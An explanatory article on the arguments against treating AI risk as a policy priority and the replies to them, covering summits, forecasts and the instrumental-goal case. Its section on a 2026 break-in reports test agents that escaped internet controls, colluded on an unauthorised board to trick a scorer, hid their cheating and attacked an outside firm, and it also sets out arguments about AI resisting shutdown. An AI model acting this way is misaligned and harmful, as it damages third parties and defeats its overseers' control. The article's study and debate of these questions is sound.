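# Arguments against making AI risk a policy priority, and the replies to them

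## What does it mean to make AI risk a policy priority, and who objects?

In policy debate, AI risk is the possibility of severe and widespread harm from artificial intelligence through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Since 2023, many scientists, company heads and campaigners have asked governments to treat it as a priority. Others object for reasons that have little in common. Some think the danger is imaginary or exaggerated, while others think much of it is real but want attention, money or legislation directed elsewhere. By 2 December 2026, the dispute had reached the floor of the US Senate, where Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared AI a "national emergency" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

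### Kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intends and carries out with the help of AI. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study of the objections to AI risk, cites this case. The researchers meant no harm, but someone else with such a system might. The system's marginal risk is how much it would add to what that person could do without it.

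In an accident, the system fails at its job and causes harm that nobody intended. Language models, for instance, sometimes make up answers. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, did so about 37% of the time, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). An engineer at a waterworks who acted on a made-up answer could accidentally poison a town.

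Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it may do so very competently. Brookings describes a program that developers trained to collect points in a computer racing game, assuming that points would go with winning. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting points and never finishing. A more serious example came in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around OpenAI's safeguards during a test and attacked outside systems. The episode is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* lists it among the events behind the present alarm. The line between misalignment and accident is not sharp, and one could also call this episode an accident, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen.

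The most serious fears about misalignment concern superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Misuse is possible without superintelligence. Today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may be enough, and so may a narrow tool like the one that designed the chemical weapons. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes, privacy loss and lost work.

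### Catastrophic or existential

A catastrophic risk is a risk of millions of deaths, or comparable damage, from which humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Writers on both sides fail to distinguish the two. Swoboda and colleagues found that the critic Aidan Gomez, who heads an AI company, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Joy Buolamwini, another critic, moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without noting the shifts. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn of AI risk, treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" for extinction, because the public argument is mostly about that.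 They note that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

Using the same word for catastrophe and extinction can mislead governments, which weigh risks partly by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe that kills 10 million people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and that extinction, which kills 8 billion, has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected losses are then 100,000 and 800,000 deaths. A minister who confuses the two may multiply the catastrophe's probability by extinction's death toll and get 80 million, a hundred times the correct figure for extinction. Or the minister may multiply extinction's probability by the catastrophe's death toll, get 1,000, and dismiss the risk.

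The same confusion can arise with real estimates. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A listener cannot tell from that phrase which of the two he means.

Catastrophe and extinction also call for different remedies. After a catastrophe, a government can still rebuild and change the law, so it makes sense to spend on resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from any shock. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it, so people who take that possibility seriously tend to want limits on developers in advance. People who worry only about catastrophes can reasonably settle for less.

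### From Mars to New Delhi

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*; also posted by Robohub on 27 February 2015). He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on the problem productively so far ahead. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

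By 2023, some groups were treating the risk as more immediate. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

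The statement's signatories drew as much notice as its wording. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. Leaders of Meta did not, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments should address this risk while also grappling with immediate ones such as misinformation. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked that day whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and a *Nature* editorial of the same year argued that doomsday talk draws attention away from the harms of existing AI. The statement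 warned only of extinction and called for no particular measure.

Governments chose softer words at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It does not use the word "extinction". It names misuse and problems of control as sources of danger, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also calls bias, privacy and fairness critically important, so the first diplomatic text on frontier AI did not treat present and future dangers as competing priorities.

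A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. Its declaration had only 11 signatories, but a number of AI companies made safety commitments. The emphasis shifted at the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which the French hosts named the AI Action Summit, using "action" to mean adoption. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a meeting of more than 1,000 people where innovation and investment crowded out safety and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused for nearly opposite reasons, so a missing signature is poor evidence of where a government stands on AI risk. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while the Americans reportedly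 disliked its multilateral tone and its references to inclusivity and the environment.

At the most recent AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration without binding commitments. This time the United States was one of them, even though its delegation head, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, also includes two reactions from outside government. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took American support as a sign that the text suited the industry. Russell thought it most important "that there are any commitments at all". The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

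The disagreement became public in Washington in September 2026, when Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and President Donald Trump rejected the idea.

### Four meanings of "priority"

A government can make a problem a priority by giving it legislative time, public money or a dedicated institution, or by imposing legal requirements on those who cause it. Advocates of action on AI risk usually want more than one of these measures, but each has its own drawbacks and opponents.

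Legislative time is scarce, and the US Congress has so far discussed AI risk more than it has voted on it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported in mid-September 2026 that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. By December, AP saw a new opening for the Democrats, who were about to retake Congress, but expected the slow pace of lawmaking to work against them. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* also complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard, an ancient tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

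Money is easier to count, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to AI risk. The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two official aims are to promote AI as a driver of prosperity and to promote its trustworthy and safe use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Only part of this modest sum is therefore for AI risk, and that part can't be separated from the rest.

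The clearest example of a dedicated institution is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched around the time of the Bletchley summit and described to Parliament as the first in the world. Its task was to build the state's own capacity to test models and study their safety. Such work doesn't prohibit anyone from doing anything. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

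Restrictions on developers vary widely in strictness. The accord that Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September 2026 is at the mild end and relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on such audits, would make them compulsory for every developer of frontier models. Sanders's bill goes much further and would ban superintelligent systems and pause work on other advanced ones until new safety rules are in place. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

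Someone can accept one of these and reject another. Brookings argued in a 2025 commentary that policymakers should devote most of their time to more urgent problems, but that research on misalignment "can and should continue". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, accepts restraint but not a special law. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models are really dangerous, but should not use the occasion to seek special regulatory treatment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta delayed one of his company's products over safety concerns but still opposes an industry-wide slowdown. The claim that AI risk should not be a priority is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies which of the four they reject.

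### Seven objections

The case against making AI risk a policy priority consists of several separate objections, which don't fit together very well, and few people hold all of them. Someone who thinks the threat isn't real has no need to argue that other threats matter more, and it is possible to be very afraid of AI and still think existing law is sufficient. The proponents named here are examples, and some make more than one objection.

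- The threat is not real. Trump has called fears that AI could take over the world a "hoax", as The Indian Express noted.
- There is a danger, but the warnings overstate it. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in September 2026, in remarks that Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* reported.
- AI will spread slowly enough for societies to manage it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue.
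- Present harms matter more, and talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from them. This is the distraction argument. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, wants the focus on known problems such as misinformation, bias and the loss of privacy.
- Other risks or goals are more urgent. For Trump the goal is to win the AI race: whoever wins with AI wins, he told reporters, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.
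- The warnings serve the people who issue them. The investor Michael Burry called the companies' appeals for a slowdown "self-serving", since a slower race would favour the firms already in front.
- AI needs no policy of its own. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

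## Is the threat real?

Trump called the threat a "hoax" without giving an argument, but other people deny it for reasons that deserve an answer. Some think that superintelligence is a confused idea, or that language models cannot lead to it. Others argue that machines have no desires, that humans would stop a dangerous system in time, or that the alarming incidents so far happened in artificial tests. These objections all concern AI systems that escape human control. They barely apply to misuse, because a person who uses AI to plan a poisoning already intends harm.

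### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect in 2026 that the AI industry has never properly defined its goal of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Companies typically describe AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, but Ball writes that they say no when asked whether this includes empathy. He says this leaves a collection of abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell, such as doing mathematics, and he calls it "utterly arbitrary and scientifically meaningless" as an account of human intelligence. He adds that the real successes have been systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

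In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a more abstract version of the objection, which David Chalmers discussed in 2010. Intelligence consists of many capacities, including learning, language and creativity, and these may not add up to a single quantity. If they don't, a machine could beat humans at one task after another without ever being "more intelligent" overall.

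The usual reply is to define superintelligence by what a system can do. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that what matters is whether an AI is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, not whether it is conscious or has "true" intelligence. This answers Ball's objection as far as safety is concerned. A grab-bag of skills may be a poor description of the human mind, but an AI whose skills include computer intrusion, persuasion and long-range planning could still do great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the problem of a single scale by imagining a mind that thinks ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. The danger may not even require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of human-level AIs run much of the economy and many weapons systems, and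 come into conflict with people.

A separate engineering objection is that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, does not believe they will lead to it. Critics such as Gary Marcus argue that making the models larger will not teach them to plan. There may also be too little human writing left to train them on, and models may learn badly from text that other models produced.

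Bengio conceded in 2024 that the chatbots of the time reasoned and planned less well than people. But AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already planned better than any human within its game, so he thought the missing step might be a way to combine the two abilities. He also pointed out that an AI could speed up progress without matching humans at everything. If it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Cappelen and colleagues think that the limits of language models matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. This weakens their reply, since governments plan for decades at most. Bengio answers that laws and treaties also take years or decades to put in place, and that nobody knows whether they or the more capable AI will come first.

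Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only produce plausible text. ExploitGym, a test OpenAI uses, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, so at least one model had done so for each of the other 700. In July, OpenAI's agents also found flaws in another company's live systems that the company did not know about.

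One success in any number of attempts is enough to count towards the figure of 700, so it is not a pass rate. Computer security is also easier to train for than work whose results take years to judge, because a machine can often check at once whether an attempt has worked. The agents' judgement was poor, too. Some spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Their performance refutes the claim that language models can do nothing dangerous by themselves, but it does not show that such models will become superintelligent.

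### Why would a machine want to harm anyone?

A computer does not fear death or crave power, so it may have no reason to turn on people. The philosopher Gallow, whom Cappelen and colleagues cite, asks why an intelligent agent could not have an intellect without any desires. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sceptical for nearly the opposite reason. She doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing.

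The standard reply is the argument from instrumental goals, which Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed. An instrumental goal is something that a system pursues only because it helps with something else. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
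2. Whatever final goal a system has, certain intermediate goals will help it. These include staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving its own abilities and keeping its final goal unchanged.
3. A system that can improve itself may become better at improving itself, so its abilities could quickly outrun those of humans.
4. Its users notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to switch it off or change its goal. Either would keep it from reaching the goal it has, so it resists.
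5. By this time it plans and persuades better than they do, and they cannot regain control.

An AI system could try to avoid being switched off without having feelings. Suppose a firm tells a system to keep a warehouse full. If someone switches the system off, the shelves will empty, so a plan in which it stays on scores higher and the system chooses that plan. It needs no fear to do this, just as a chess program needs none to protect its king. Bengio adds that a few people would welcome rule by AI, and that one of them could simply give a system the goal of preserving itself.

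He also explains why an instruction to behave well might not be enough. Suppose developers give a system a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, no problem arises. If it is hard, the system has to search for ways to satisfy both, and it may find an interpretation that meets the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose, much as companies' lawyers do with tax law.

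Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines this reasoning more closely than most sceptics do, although she takes the risk seriously herself. She grants that a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure, would seek power under most goals. But the necessary calculations are intractable, so every real system falls short of this. A thermostat falls very far short, while at the other extreme Grace imagines a device that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A useful product could be much closer to the thermostat. A household robot might tidy reliably by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and never look for new ways to get a tidy house. Customers might even prefer it, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's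 success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also doubts that many goals would make a takeover worthwhile. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. Grace admits that taking over the universe would help her own search for romance, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering. A takeover might be easier for an AI, but the argument works only if it is easy enough to beat the AI's alternatives, and nobody has established that.

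An AI's values also don't have to match ours perfectly. Image generators learned what faces look like from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values from examples might come close enough too, though Grace acknowledges that this argument fails if the system only pretends to have learned them.

Grace's most awkward objection is about corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can. If "AI system" is replaced with "corporation" throughout the argument, it seems to prove that corporations will destroy humanity, which hardly anyone believes. Perhaps corporations won't do so because they consist of people or aren't clever enough, but then the argument about AI should include that reason and show that AI is different. Bengio uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose,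 citing fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide to show that organisations in pursuit of profit will harm the public when nobody stops them. Both can be right, since Grace's point is that societies have survived the harm.

Cappelen and colleagues answer the hope that AI systems will be tame by arguing that AI companies want to sell artificial workers, and that a good worker promotes its employer's success over long periods, often at other people's expense. If a developer produced a very capable AI that took no interest in human affairs, it would build another that it could use. This reply weakens the part of Grace's case that depends on demand. In 2022 she could imagine that demand would mostly be for systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output, but OpenAI now trains and sells agents that delegate work to one another. The reply does not affect her point about the cost of a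 takeover. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Could humans stop it in time?

The psychologist Steven Pinker's remedy for a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had at least partly changed his mind, saying that AI does pose an existential risk, although he was thinking of malicious users rather than a superintelligence.

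*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. They observe that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and argue that AI cannot do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably realise that it needed them much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without humans only if the economy were fully automated, from mines to chip factories, and robotics is developing far more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues consider extinction extremely unlikely, though not impossible, and expect plenty of warning if that changes.

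Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after the world has passed several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the creation of a fully automated economy, the decision to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
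4. Therefore, humans can prevent an existential threat from superintelligence by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is only about what humans can do. To rule out a threat, the argument would also have to show that they will do it. Many people who fear AI accept the argument, and the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause was an attempt to use the first checkpoint. Pinker is reassured that nobody has to build a dangerous machine, but the letter's signatories saw this as a reason to act before someone did.

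Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be better than people at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. It could pay for its own resources by making money on the financial markets. It wouldn't need anyone to give it access to weapons if it could break in. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere beforehand or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

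This reply is convincing for a superintelligence, but largely because a superintelligence is defined as having the abilities that defeat the checkpoints. A system somewhat above human level might not have them. Grace argues that humans owe their power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and only a little to individual brains. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. On this view, a single AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann would still depend on the people around it, and the later checkpoints might hold. They would be less likely to hold against a very large number of such systems working together.

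The decision not to build the system is a more promising checkpoint, because developers do not yet face a superior opponent when they make it. It works only if they can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and all of them then hold back. AI models have sometimes gained new abilities without warning, and attempts to look inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down what they find. No leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs in 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company, and the delay covered only its own models.

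Those who warn of extinction usually have to explain how it would happen, and their stories sound speculative. Cappelen and two fellow philosophers instead ask sceptics to explain how humanity survives, and find four main possibilities, which they call survival stories. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, powerful systems exist but have no goal that gives them reason to destroy humanity. In oversight, some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

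Each story about how humanity survives advanced AI has its own difficulty. The money and talent now going into AI make a technical plateau less likely, as does the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A ban would require rival states and companies to give up an advantage together. Alignment requires less than many people assume, since even a system that cared only about abstract mathematics would qualify. But such a system might still compete with people for energy or resist their control. Oversight must work almost perfectly for a very long time, although each safeguard relies on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

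Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, and "AI Survival Stories" illustrates the odds with some arithmetic. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, that falls to 1 in 10,000. These percentages are only illustrative, but the arithmetic shows how confident a person must be, on several separate questions, to regard the danger as negligible.

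Much of the pessimism comes from the time frame, which is a few thousand years. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of disaster would be about 63% over 1,000 years, but about 2% over the next 20. A sceptic can also reject the new burden of proof. Anyone who asks for a survival story is assuming that a powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something prevented it, and Grace's objections are to that assumption.

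### The Hugging Face break-in

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could persuade humanity to ban dangerous research, but only if an AI system clearly caused it and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Otherwise people will be tempted to blame human error. An AI system clearly caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and the argument since then has been about whether developers could easily have avoided it.

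OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents, most of them running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, where they took full control of at least one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

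Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises it under the same title. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

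The purposes that the agents stated in their written reasoning were rather petty. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Other agents were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for access that the group could use. The agents made many attempts to hide evidence of cheating, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

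A sceptic can accept all this and still call the incident an artefact of testing. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into things, removed some of their restraints and given them tasks that might have no solution. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also states, in a section heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

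The Hugging Face breach was also, on any reading, a failure of ordinary security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. People who take this view think the remedy is better isolation, faster alarms and clearer responsibility.

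Others see the attack as the beginning of a loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to weak security, but also to several kinds of misalignment: the agents cheated, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

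The two readings are compatible, because misalignment explains why the agents tried to get out and poor security explains how they succeeded. Better security might have kept them in, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. In May, before the July test, agents had already begun to communicate without permission and reach the internet during training, and OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent over one of the training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents show that July was not a one-off, but their rate is unknown because nobody has compared the count with the number of times that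 agents behaved as intended.

The incident also bears on the two older disputes. As the argument from instrumental goals predicts, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful later. But others ended their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Self-preservation is usually the first example given of an instrumental goal, yet these agents gave it up when stopping was more useful. The reasons Greenblatt lists all concern the test or how to pass it, and none resembles a plan to take over the world.

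The dates of the Hugging Face break-in are a discouraging answer to Schmidt's old question about whether humans would notice. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. People noticed the agents and stopped them, but the victim noticed before OpenAI did, and these agents were not superintelligent.

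Nobody outside OpenAI can yet determine how to divide the blame between the model and the company. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. They took no payment, but they did not check OpenAI's own report.

### From denial to likelihood

Intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case it makes no sense to call a machine more intelligent than humans overall. This is the one denial of the threat that survives in its original form, but it is only an objection to the wording, because the danger depends on what a machine can do. The claim that language models cannot lead to superintelligence is a forecast about research, and it could turn out to be right.

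Machines have no desires in the human sense, but they can pursue goals without them. Grace makes the better objection that few goals would make a takeover worth the trouble, which is a claim about likelihood. Once everyone agrees that humans could use their checkpoints, the belief that they will is also a claim about likelihood. The attack reached a real company that had no part in the test, so such incidents are not confined to tests. A sceptic can still argue that they will be rare and mild when the safeguards are on.

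## Is the danger overstated?

Someone can accept that AI might kill a great many people and still think the warnings exaggerate the chance, the scale or AI's role. Published estimates of the chance range from about 0.1% to 25%, and some critics think governments should ignore them all.

### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or another relevant field. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants spent four months explaining their forecasts to one another and could earn money by being persuasive.

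The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

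The experts may have been too gloomy. About 42% of the experts across all subjects, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which fear of AI is common. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence of what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. This would also explain why the sceptics were so reluctant to change their minds.

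The form of the question may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because the experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two medians.

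In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended the worried group. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. They forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

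The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. That fall is little evidence that the sceptics persuaded them, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

The two groups understood each other's arguments and agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would wipe out humanity, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. They differed about speed. The worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by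 2450. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out. Many of these sceptics therefore believed that the warnings were about four centuries early rather than false.

The institute's more recent surveys ask about catastrophe instead of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

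| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts were answering "if" questions, so neither row is a forecast. But the table shows that two people who agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be can give estimates of the danger this century that differ fivefold, because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

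The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought this 62% likely and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters doubted the extreme outcomes, but they are evidently not complacent about AI in general.

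### How earlier forecasts fared

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers, and both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on four tests of AI ability. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

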